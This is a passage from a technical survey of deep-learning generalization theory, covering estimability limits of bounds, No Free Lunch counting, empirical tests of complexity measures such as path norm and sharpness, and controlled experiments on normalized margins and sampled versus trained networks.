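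Gastpar and colleagues therefore allow the estimator to use a complete description of the algorithm, and find a trade-off between learning and estimating the error. Suppose an algorithm has a true error of at most ε when the correct labelling belongs to one part of the family, H₀. In an overparameterized setting, it must then often have an error of at least α when the labelling belongs to the rest, H₁. If the two parts often produce the same training sets, the estimator cannot tell from the algorithm and the sample which part the labelling came from. It gives the same estimate in both cases, so it is off by at least (α − ε)/2 in at least one of them.

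Parity functions give a concrete example. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain positions in a string are 1. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings. Suppose a learner chooses a parity that ignores the first bit whenever one fits the training data, and its training examples are 110 with label 1 and 011 with label 0. Only two parities fit, the parity of the last two bits and the first bit on its own. The learner returns the parity of the last two bits, which has a true error of 0 if it generated the labels and 1/2 if the first bit did. Any estimate of that error from the training examples is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

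The general result applies to learners that favour a suitable set of 2^m parities when they have m examples. If the inputs have d bits and m is less than d, then for some parity every estimator of the learner's true error is off by at least 1/4 with probability above 14%. For deterministic learners with between 6 and d examples, the 14% becomes 32%. The result is stronger for rules with 11 labels, which add multiples of the inputs modulo 11. The learner's true error is then either 0 or 10/11, and every estimator is off by at least 0.45 more than 40% of the time, while flipping a coin between the two possible errors would be wrong 50% of the time. This holds even though the learner finds the correct rule about 91% of the time when that rule is in the favoured set.

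A bad learner's error can be just as hard to estimate as a good learner's. If we reverse every label that a parity learner outputs, its error becomes either 1 or 1/2, and it is just as hard to tell which.

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that "an algorithm cannot perform well and be certain of it when it does". This holds only when the evidence comes from the training data. A wrong parity function would classify all of 20 held-out examples correctly about one time in a million.

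The trade-off also depends on the size of the favoured set. Suppose a learner has 40 examples of 100 bits each but favours only 2²⁰ parities. Each wrong parity fits all 40 examples with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so by the union bound the chance that any wrong favoured parity fits is at most about one in a million. If the learner returns a favoured parity, it is almost certainly the right one. This finite-family argument makes the error easy to estimate, but the favoured set contains only one in 2⁸⁰ of all the parities.

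### No Free Lunch

A small favoured set of functions is useful only if it contains a good one, and the training data cannot guarantee that it does. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by proving a simple version of the No Free Lunch theorem with a counting argument. With N possible inputs and k labels, k^(N−m) functions fit the labels of m observed inputs. At every unobserved input, exactly 1/k of these functions give each possible label, so every learner's error rate on unobserved inputs, averaged over these functions, is 1 − 1/k. In their example, the inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and three observations leave about 288 quintillion possible functions, split equally among the 19 possible values at 0.

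The No Free Lunch theorem limits how well a learner can predict, and the estimability results limit how well anyone can tell from the training data whether it has succeeded. The proof of the 1/8 result combines the two, using a count of this kind to show that the random algorithm can only guess on unseen points.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a small family prevents overfitting but does not guarantee a good fit. If the correct function in the same example is the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), no linear rule agrees with it on more than three of the 19 inputs. With uniformly drawn inputs and plenty of data, the best linear rule's training error and true error would both be about 84%. A bound on the true error could be very tight even though the rule would be useless.

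The alternative is to allow every function but penalize some more than others. The learner can then always fit the data, but the penalties prevent overfitting only if they happen to suit the problem. Experience with earlier problems does not remove this difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a series of learning problems as one larger problem, repeat the count, and find that every function is still possible in the next problem, whatever functions were correct before. They conclude that a useful preference must come from outside the data, and propose favouring functions that short computer programs can produce when given all existing information. No program can compute this ideal preference exactly, and it does not provide a numerical bound for a trained network.

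### Objections and the proposed remedy

These counting arguments treat all labellings as equally relevant, but real labellings are not arbitrary. Gastpar and colleagues describe their theorem as applying even to a simple setting, such as drawing half as many examples as there are images in a fixed collection of photographs. The images in that setting are simple, but almost all the possible labellings look like coin flips, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels. The theorem therefore does not show how loose a bound must be for labels that people would give to photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that their definition of overparameterized arguably does not fit the cases of practical interest.

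The trade-off in the parity example is relevant to some neural networks, because small fully connected networks can represent parities and stochastic gradient descent provably learns a suitable set of them with certain architectures. These results are not evidence that ordinary image classifiers face the same ambiguity.

Researchers also disagree about which published bounds the first theorem covers. Gastpar and colleagues include VC, Rademacher, norm and margin bounds, along with PAC-Bayes bounds that have a fixed prior, because their formulas use only the family, the trained classifier and the training set. It is less clear whether the theorem covers bounds based on distance from initialization, because the starting weights are part of the training algorithm. But once those weights are fixed, the formula depends only on the trained weights and the data, which supports including these bounds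 too.

One can also reject uniform tightness as a goal. It is easy to compare a bound with the measured test error of a particular trained network, and if one only wants a guarantee for that network, it is reasonable to ignore whether the bound is loose for other algorithms. This argument is less convincing if the bound is supposed to explain why the network generalizes. If the same formula is loose for other algorithms or distributions, its tightness here depends on some property of the data or the algorithm that the theorem does not mention.

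Gastpar and colleagues propose stating that property. A paper could specify the distributions for which its bound is tight, as results for Gaussian inputs already do in part. Or it could make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the kind of learning that causes the trade-off. Their example is a PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy computed for MNIST in 2017, one of the first non-vacuous bounds for overparameterized networks. It relies on an unstated assumption, such as that stochastic gradient descent finds a flat minimum close to the starting weights for this kind of data. Stating the assumption lets researchers investigate when it holds.

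These theorems do not apply to bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the distribution, and some information-theoretic bounds of this kind are tight in practice. But Gastpar and colleagues object that the ones people can compute accurately do not explain why learning succeeded, so they are no more useful than a validation set.

The estimability theorems apply to every kind of bound, but only when the same bound must work for many distributions. They therefore do not replace Nagarajan and Kolter's linear counterexample, which rules out a tight two-sided uniform convergence bound even when the bound can use full knowledge of a single distribution.

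### Which algorithms have tight bounds

In later work, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, consider a fixed algorithm and a given collection of distributions, and require the estimate to be accurate only on average over the collection. They prove two negative results about algorithms that return a member of a favoured set F whenever one fits the data:

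- If a family has a large VC dimension d and there are at most √d/10 examples, one can choose F and a collection of distributions so that every estimator misses by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6.
- If F has about 2^m members and any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, there is a collection for which every estimator misses by almost 1/4 with probability at least 0.16.

The first result applies only to very small samples. For a VC dimension of one million, it covers at most 100 examples, and Gastpar and colleagues leave open the case where m is much larger than √d but much smaller than d. The second result is consistent with the parity calculation above, where 40 examples were enough for a favoured set of 2²⁰ members. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong classifiers, so m examples are only just enough to single out one of 2^m.

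They also prove that an algorithm has a tight bound for that collection if it is stable enough, meaning that removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. If we remove 1,000 examples, retrain on the rest and test on the ones removed, we can estimate the new classifier's true error to within 0.043 with 95% confidence. When the algorithm is stable, the original classifier has nearly the same error. The parity learner is not stable in this sense, because removing one example can allow another parity to fit and change the true error from 0 to 1/2.

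Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss, which is how much the true error still varies once we know the training set. This variance is the smallest mean squared error that any estimator of the true error can achieve. If the two parities that fit the three-bit examples are equally likely to be correct, the true error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. The variance is then 1/16, so the best estimate is off by 1/4. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends estimability from a classifier's mistakes to other events that depend on the data.

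Stability is less helpful for evaluating an algorithm than for evaluating one classifier it has trained. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, study how well one can measure an algorithm's ability to learn from training sets of a given size when data are limited and the distribution is unknown. They prove that this measurement remains difficult even if the algorithm is assumed to be stable, unless it is so stable that it returns essentially the same model every time.

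## Testing complexity measures by changing how networks are trained

Even a vacuous bound can depend on the quantity that explains generalization. If a small path norm makes networks generalize, networks with smaller path norms should tend to have smaller generalization gaps. Researchers test such ideas by training many networks under different settings and comparing each network's complexity measure with its test error.

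### Correlation and common causes

*Neural Expansion* (2026) proposes that networks generalize because of their "ray coverage", which is based on how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the network's label changes. As a small MNIST network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data), its ray coverage and test accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.99. This fits the proposed explanation, but we would also expect it if ray coverage were a by-product of training. The total electricity used during training would also correlate strongly with accuracy, and it does not make a network generalize. The paper also reports experiments that change ray coverage directly, which are a better test if nothing else changes.

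Comparing networks trained for the same number of epochs can also be misleading, because some learn faster and end with a lower training loss. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) noticed that the training loss in such comparisons could predict the generalization gap very well, so any complexity measure that merely reflected the loss would also appear to be a good predictor.

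A quantity can appear in a valid bound without affecting the error. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weight vector is the shortest that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its true error has a bound that grows with the length of this vector. But halving the weights after training halves the formula's value without changing any predicted label, so the true error stays the same. The length is informative only because of how the algorithm chose it. If a short vector gives every training example a margin of at least 1, there is a wide gap between the classes in the training data.

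### Two large comparisons

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width), with three values per setting. Repetitions and a second data set, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000. The researchers stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would explain as little of the generalization gap as possible. They then compared 40 complexity measures with that gap.

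They calculated two scores from Kendall's τ. The simpler one is τ over all the networks together. For the other, Ψ, they took groups of networks that differed in only one setting, calculated τ within each group, and averaged first over the groups for that setting and then over the seven settings. To show why the second score matters, they considered a measure that detects a network's depth but is otherwise random. On their networks it would have an overall τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

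| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral measure | −0.54 | −0.43 |

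The best measure, worst-case sharpness, is based on how far the weights can be moved in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10%. Its Ψ was slightly higher than the 0.49 scored by the true gap with random noise of 2 percentage points added. The spectral measure, which resembles the 2017 margin bound, ranked networks in the wrong order more often than the right one for every setting. More dropout, for example, usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Deeper networks also had smaller gaps but larger spectral measures.

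Ψ prevents a measure from scoring well just by detecting one influential setting, but it does not remove common causes. Among networks that differ only in learning rate, that rate may change both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested how much information a measure gives about the gap when up to two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, worst-case sharpness scored 0.054 and the path norm 0.024, while the true gap with noise added scored 0.164. The remaining settings can still be common causes, and the test cannot include all seven because no variation in settings would remain.

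Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging. A measure that was always right in 90% of comparisons and always wrong in the other 10% would have a high average τ of 0.8, but the 10% is a serious problem if the measure is supposed to explain generalization. They proposed judging each measure by its worst case over a family of "environments". In their main experiment, an environment is a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 3 or 4 with everything else equal. A measure's error in an environment is the share of network pairs it puts in the wrong order.

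They trained 10,000 networks, using 10 random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They ignored pairs of networks whose test errors were too close to rank reliably, which with 10,000 test images meant a difference below about 2 percentage points. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one environment.

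This is a harsh standard, because a single bad environment is enough for the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope, and they used the failures to look for it:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some measures based on Frobenius norms increased with the training set for shallow, narrow networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for other norms.
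- Most measures failed in many of the environments where depth changed. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- Width barely affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the removal of noisy pairs, and every measure failed badly in at least one of them.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the spectral measure and the distance from initialization had moved in the wrong direction.

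The two studies used different ranges of settings. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, and none in the later one did. How well a measure ranks networks therefore depends on which networks one compares. Still, when Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line from each measure to the size of the gap, many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant prediction. PAC-Bayes measures of flatness and the path norm were among the best.

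### Large changes in the measure, small changes in the error

Both comparisons test whether a measure changes in the right direction. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also ask whether it changes by a reasonable amount. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training barely affects the test error but greatly changes the measure or reverses its trend.

In their main example, they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They changed only the optimizer or the learning rate:

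| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm with little data | Trend with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls and rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

(Adam is an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.) The test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the differences.

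The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. With a learning rate of 0.01, it slowly declined under gradient descent with momentum but rose under Adam, while the test error stayed similar. When Zhang and Louis randomized a growing share of the labels, the path norm fell at a learning rate of 0.001 and rose at 0.1, both with momentum. Testing only one of these learning rates would lead to the wrong conclusion about how harder data affect the norm.

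Zhang and Louis suggest that different optimisers favour different ways of fitting the training data exactly. In linear regression, the sum of the weights' absolute values can keep growing or level off as the training set grows, depending on which norm the learner minimises. They offer the linear regression case only as an analogy for deep networks.

To see how common such swings are, they trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 7 learning rates, 2 optimizers, 2 stopping rules and 8 random seeds. They then looked at pairs of networks with the same architecture and data whose test errors were within 1 percentage point. The median factor by which each measure differed was:

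| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise scaled to the weights | 1.09 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| Original PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the path norm typically differed by a factor of 4.8, so the jump of about six orders of magnitude in the main example is an extreme case. The product of spectral norms differs by such a large factor because small differences multiply across the layers.

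Stability alone does not make a measure useful. The number of weights is perfectly stable because training cannot change it, but it had a negative correlation with the gap in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. The original PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the size of the weights with the amount of noise they tolerate, has a different weakness. It is steadier than the path norm, but Zhang and Louis found that it could not tell easy data from hard data. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The test errors were clearly different, and the error fell fastest with more data on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. The PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value and the same slope on all three. (A bound based on functions instead of weights did put them in the right order.)

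In another test, Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of the MNIST training images in one way and those of the test images in another, so that a network could learn nothing that would help it classify the test images. A fully connected network's test error rose from about 3% to about 50%, close to guessing in this experiment. Its path norm ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 depending on the optimizer and stopping rule, and some of these values were lower than some measured on intact images.

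### Why weights can grow without changing any prediction

Two networks with the same test error may still have learned different functions, and one could argue that a good measure should reflect the difference. Zhang and Louis agree that optimizers can change the function, so they constructed a case in which the weights differ enormously but the functions are identical.

Many modern networks normalize the output of each layer to a standard size. If every trainable layer is normalized in this way, multiplying all its weights by a positive number c changes no prediction. Building on a 2019 result by Li and Arora, they showed how to make c grow throughout training:

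1. The loss is the same at weights w and cw. The larger weights have to move c times as far for the same change in loss, so the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w.
2. Suppose an ordinary training step moves w by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. The matching step for the larger weights is −cηg. Since their gradient is only g/c, they need a learning rate of c²η.
3. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. This changes only their scale, so we can weaken the decay, let the weights grow, and raise the learning rate to compensate.
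4. If we do this at every step, the learning rate grows exponentially. After t steps, the weights are α^(−t) times those of the original run, for a constant α slightly below 1, and both networks have made the same predictions throughout.

The theorem also covers momentum. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, α can be 0.9995. After 20,000 steps, the weights are about 22,000 times as large as in the original run. With three trainable layers, the path norm is about 10¹³ times as large, because each path multiplies one weight from every layer.

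Zhang and Louis tried this with a normalized, fully connected network on MNIST. As they increased the growth rate, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. The rise in the original PAC-Bayes measure is more surprising than the rise in the path norm, since weights that are c times as large should tolerate c times as much noise. The measure may have risen because the output layer was fixed, so it could not tolerate the extra noise.

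The argument applies to measures computed from the raw weights, but Jiang et al. and Dziugaite et al. first merged each normalization step into the weights of the layer before it. Batch normalization, the usual kind in image classifiers, divides each layer's output by its typical size, so merging cancels c and the merged weights would be essentially the same in both runs. The bounds for plain ReLU networks apply only to the merged network, so this example is a reason to calculate norms carefully but does not refute the bounds.

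### Corrupted and perturbed test images

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measures still rank networks correctly when the test images differ from the training images. The researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted or perturbed versions with the same labels. The bounds in the earlier sections do not cover this case because they assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

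Their most practical test was to use each measure to choose one network from a set of candidates. The aim was to minimize the difference between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on the altered test images. A score of 0 means that the measure chose the best network in the set, and 1 means that it chose the worst:

| How the network was chosen | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
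| Sharpness times distance from initialization | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Accuracy on ordinary held-out images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| At random | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

Sharpness again did well, but its interval overlaps with that of ordinary held-out accuracy, which is much simpler to measure. The comparison used only 26 sets of candidates, some of which shared networks, and Nakai and colleagues had not decided in advance on the rule for including networks. They also point out that a small difference in accuracy does not imply high accuracy.

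The results also depended on which training setting varied. For one architecture, many measures ranked networks no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but did much better when the weight decay varied. A measure of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy had a Ψ of 0.36 for the same architecture on corrupted images, but only 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two architectures. Nakai and colleagues do not interpret any of these results as causal.

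### Many quantities change together

All these comparisons rely on changing training settings, and one setting can affect many quantities. A higher learning rate can change the norms, margins, sharpness and training time. Jiang and colleagues kept the training loss almost equal by stopping every network at the same loss value. But the networks then needed different numbers of steps, and the number needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a Ψ of −0.28 with the gap. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would have kept the training time equal but allowed the loss to vary.

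A complexity measure may track the generalization gap across all training settings only because both depend on something else. A failure to track the gap can also be ambiguous. If the path norm increases and the error stays the same, the larger norm may be harmless, or a larger margin may have offset its effect.

One alternative is to penalize a measure during training and see whether the error falls. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why this test may be inconclusive. The penalty could make the network harder to train, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low, so the penalty would have no visible effect even if the measure mattered. Separating the effect of the norm from that of the margin requires setting one directly while holding the other fixed.

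## Controlled experiments on normalized margin

In those comparisons, the researchers chose training settings and measured the resulting norms and margins. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, set the norms and margins directly. They produced pairs of networks with nearly the same normalized margins but very different test accuracy. They also found that in ordinary training, networks with larger normalized margins generalize better.

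### Training a network to a chosen margin

Take a ReLU network with L weight matrices, where W_l turns d_{l−1} numbers into d_l numbers. The Frobenius-normalized margin on an example (x, y) is

margin · ( √d₀ / ‖x‖ ) · ∏ ( √d_l / ‖W_l‖_F ),

with the product running over the layers. Like the spectrally normalized margin, it stays the same if one rescales the input or the weights. The factors √d_l keep the product close to 1 for weights of the usual size.

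In the small network from the path-norm example, W₁ has Frobenius norm √5 and W₂ has Frobenius norm 2. On the input (1, 0) the margin is 4, so the normalized margin is 4 × √2 × (√2/√5) × (√2/2) ≈ 2.53. On (0, 1) the normalized margin is half as large.

To train a network to a chosen normalized margin α, Farhang and colleagues use this recipe:

1. Rescale every training input to length √d₀. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its length becomes 28.
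2. Minimize the sum of ‖f(x_i) − αy_i‖² over the training set, where y_i is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If this loss reaches zero, the correct class always scores α and every other class scores 0, so every training margin is exactly α.
3. After each step, rescale every weight matrix to Frobenius norm √d_l.

All the normalizing factors then equal 1, and the normalized margin is α. The third step used the Nero optimizer, whose constraints are slightly stricter than necessary. It keeps each unit's incoming weight vector at length 1 and makes the weights in it sum to zero.

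The recipe controls spectral norms only loosely. A matrix's spectral norm can equal its Frobenius norm or be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension. For a five-layer MNIST network with 5,000 units per hidden layer, the product of the spectral norms can still vary by a factor of about 30 million.

### Reversing the order of the margins

Bartlett and colleagues compared networks by plotting the distribution of their spectrally normalized margins. If one network's margins all lie above another's, the first network has the smaller generalization bound. In their experiments, networks trained on true labels had larger normalized margins than networks trained on random labels.

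Farhang and colleagues reproduced this result and then reversed it. They trained five-layer networks of width 5,000 on 1,000 MNIST images, with either true or random labels, and calculated each network's spectral complexity relative to its initial weights.

| | Free weights | Fixed Frobenius norms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Gradient descent | Nero |
| Target margin, true labels | 1 | 1 |
| Target margin, random labels | 10 | 100 |
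| Test accuracy, true labels | 81% or 88% | 81% |
| Test accuracy, random labels | 8.3% | 10% |
| Larger spectrally normalized margins | True labels | Random labels |

(For the network with free weights and true labels, the paper gives both accuracies.)

With unconstrained weights, the random-label network had raw margins about ten times as large as the true-label network's, but smaller normalized margins. Fitting the random labels must therefore have made its spectral complexity more than ten times as large. With fixed Frobenius norms, its raw margins were about 100 times as large, and its normalized margins were also larger because its spectral complexity did not grow enough to offset the difference.

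The two experiments differ in the optimizer, the weight constraint and the target, so they do not show which of these caused the reversal. The result is still a counterexample to the claim that larger spectrally normalized margins always mean better predictions. It does not contradict the 2017 theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which only gives upper bounds on the errors, although Farhang and colleagues describe it as counter to Bartlett and colleagues' theory.

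In 1999, Leo Breiman showed that increasing all the training margins does not necessarily reduce the error on new data. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, revisited his result with spectrally normalized margins. They found that these margins could predict the trend of the test error when a network's capacity was comparable to the complexity of the data. When the network was too expressive, its training margins could improve throughout without preventing overfitting.

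### What the reversal implies for bounds

The reversal also limits how small a margin bound can be for the network trained on true labels:

1. Measure the threshold γ in units of the spectral complexity, and call the result s. The 2017 bound is then the fraction of examples with normalized margin at most s, plus a term proportional to 1/s and a confidence term. It depends on the weights only through the normalized margins, and raising those margins can only lower it.
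2. The theorem holds for every data distribution, including one that gives each image a random label. Under that distribution, every classifier has a true error of 90%. Unless the training set is one of the rare exceptions, the bound for the random-label network is therefore at least 90%.
3. The true-label network has smaller normalized margins, with the same number of examples and the same input lengths. Its bound is at least as large, so it is also at least 90%, although its test error is 19%.

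The 2017 bound itself is far above 90% for networks like these. The argument also covers any version improved by better constants or a better proof, as long as it uses the same information and still holds for every distribution.

Zhang and colleagues' random-label argument did not apply to margin bounds, because these bounds depend on the trained network. It does apply once someone trains a network on random labels to a large enough margin. Margin bounds could still be small for networks with margins larger than any network can reach on random labels, but the experiment does not show how large those margins would have to be.

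### Twins with and without an attack set

Farhang and colleagues trained two networks, each with two layers and a width of 2,048, on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images, with the same target margin and Frobenius norms. One network also had to fit an attack set, which consisted of 1,000 extra images with random labels. Wu and colleagues had used attack sets in 2017 to find networks that fit their training data but predict badly on new data.

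Both networks classified all their training examples correctly, and their normalized margins on the 500 shared images were nearly the same. The ordinary network had a test accuracy of 81%, and the other had 35%.

Any bound that uses only the number of examples, the Frobenius norms and the margins on the 500 shared images gives both twins nearly the same value. To be valid for the bad twin, that value must be at least about 65%, about 46 percentage points above the good twin's test error of 19%. Such a bound can still be non-vacuous, because guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%.

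The random-label argument gives the higher limit of 90%, but it applies only to bounds that hold for every distribution. The twins' limit also applies to bounds designed for MNIST alone, because the twins experiment uses ordinary MNIST digits with their true labels. Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexamples, this limit covers one-sided bounds as well, because the bad twin fits the 500 images but fails on new ones.

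A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of training sets. This is unlikely to help, since one can add an attack set to any 500 images.

A bound could avoid the problem by using a property that differs between the twins. The recipe matches their Frobenius norms but not their spectral norms, path norms or distances from initialization, and fitting 1,000 random labels probably changed some of these. A bound could also take into account how the networks were trained, and exclude those deliberately trained on wrong labels.

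### Twins found by random sampling

An attack set is an artificial way to find a bad network. In the second twin study, neither network had to fit any wrong labels:

1. Draw random weights, rescale them to fixed Frobenius norms, and check whether the network classifies five MNIST images correctly as 0 or 1. Repeat until it does.
2. Train a second network of the same architecture, with the same fixed norms, to reproduce the first network's outputs on those five images.

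The outputs matched almost exactly, with a largest relative difference of about 0.004% for the digits 0 and 1, and 0.03% for the hardest task, telling dogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Farhang and colleagues produced 1,000 pairs for each of eight widths, from 500 to 7,000 units. At some widths, the sampled and trained networks had clearly different average test accuracies. The same happened for other pairs of digits and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

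The margins and norms were practically identical, so something else must explain the difference. Farhang and colleagues suggest that random sampling and gradient training tend to produce different functions, even when those functions have the same values on the training images.

The training set had to be tiny because random networks rarely fit larger ones. If a random network is equally likely to label each image correctly or incorrectly, it fits five images about once in 32 attempts, but 500 images only once in 2⁵⁰⁰. Five examples are also too few for any useful guarantee. Even for a single classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of about 0.61 between training and test error with 95% confidence. The sampled networks with matching margins therefore reveal little about bounds, although they do show that margins do not determine the average error.

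### Sampling and training on more images

Later work has compared random sampling with gradient training on larger training sets, though without matching the margins. This work mainly concerns the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that do not. If so, training would not need a bias toward solutions that generalize. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, supported this hypothesis with experiments in which networks trained without gradients also generalized.

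Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disputed part of this evidence. They obtained 2,000 small convolutional networks by gradient training and 2,000 by random sampling, all of which fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, the gradient-trained networks had an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for the sampled networks. With standard initial weights, the gradient-trained networks averaged 96.3%, while the sampled networks' accuracy stayed about the same.

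The better-trained networks also had larger normalized margins, which could explain their advantage. But Peleg and Hein also stopped training after one epoch, when the two groups had similar normalized losses. Among networks with about the same normalized loss, the trained ones still predicted better on average. This agrees with the twin study's finding that margins do not fully explain the difference, though similar losses are a much looser match than identical outputs.

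Peleg and Hein's results also raise a doubt about the Frobenius norm. The product of Frobenius norms is only a rough upper limit on how fast a network's scores can change with its input, so they instead estimated this rate from the largest gradient on the training and test images. When they compared sampled networks of different widths at the same normalized loss, wider networks predicted better under Frobenius normalization but worse under the gradient-based normalization. They accept Frobenius normalization for comparing networks of the same architecture, as in both twin studies. Even then, twins with the same Frobenius-normalized margins may differ in how far their training images lie from the decision boundary.

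The difference between sampled and trained networks may shrink with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. Ordinary sampling would never fit hundreds of images, so they used a random walk through the weight settings, steered towards combinations of training and test accuracy that it had rarely visited. From this walk they estimated the most common test accuracy among all the networks that fit the training set. For their basic network on MNIST, the results were:

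| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The difference was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although for some it rose again between 300 and 600. Networks of the same architecture had the same Frobenius norms here because every weight had the same size, but their margins could differ. If matched twins follow the same trend, the training method would matter less on a realistic training set than the five-image study suggests.

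Theory has not yet settled how depth affects generalization in randomly sampled networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, randomly sampled solutions generalize better as depth increases, but not as width increases. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, however, extra depth made sampled networks generalize worse.

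*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives more direct evidence that attack-set twins are unusual. It estimates what share of the weight space contains networks that behave like a given trained one. That share was smaller for deliberately poisoned networks, which generalized badly, than for ordinary ones.

### Where larger margins go with better predictions

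Farhang and colleagues then asked whether the margin matters when nobody is trying to produce a bad network. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and changed the normalized margin in three ways:

- They varied the size of the initial weights and kept the target margin at 1. Networks that start with larger weights tend to end with larger weights, so the same margin of 1 becomes a smaller normalized margin.
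- They kept the initial weights the same size and varied the target margin, without constraining the weights during training.
- They used the full recipe, with fixed Frobenius norms and a range of targets.

In all three experiments, test accuracy rose with the normalized margin. When Farhang and colleagues plotted test accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the Frobenius norms, the three curves lay close together. The training settings that produced a given normalized margin made little difference to test accuracy.

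This may explain why large initial weights can reduce a network's test accuracy from good to no better than guessing, as Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur had shown earlier. The initial weights may matter mainly because they change the normalized margin.

Peleg and Hein's results fit this account. With large initial weights, their networks had large scores and a low loss as soon as they fitted the 16 images. The gradients became tiny, so training practically stopped, leaving the networks with small normalized margins and an accuracy of 83.6%. With standard initial weights, training continued, and both the margins and the accuracy were higher.

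*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different kind of margin, the distance from a training image to the network's decision boundary. In sets of networks that differed in capacity, average margin and test performance increased together. Mislabelled training images tended to have smaller margins than correctly labelled ones in the same network. However, the study varied capacity rather than setting the margins directly.

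### A Gaussian process model

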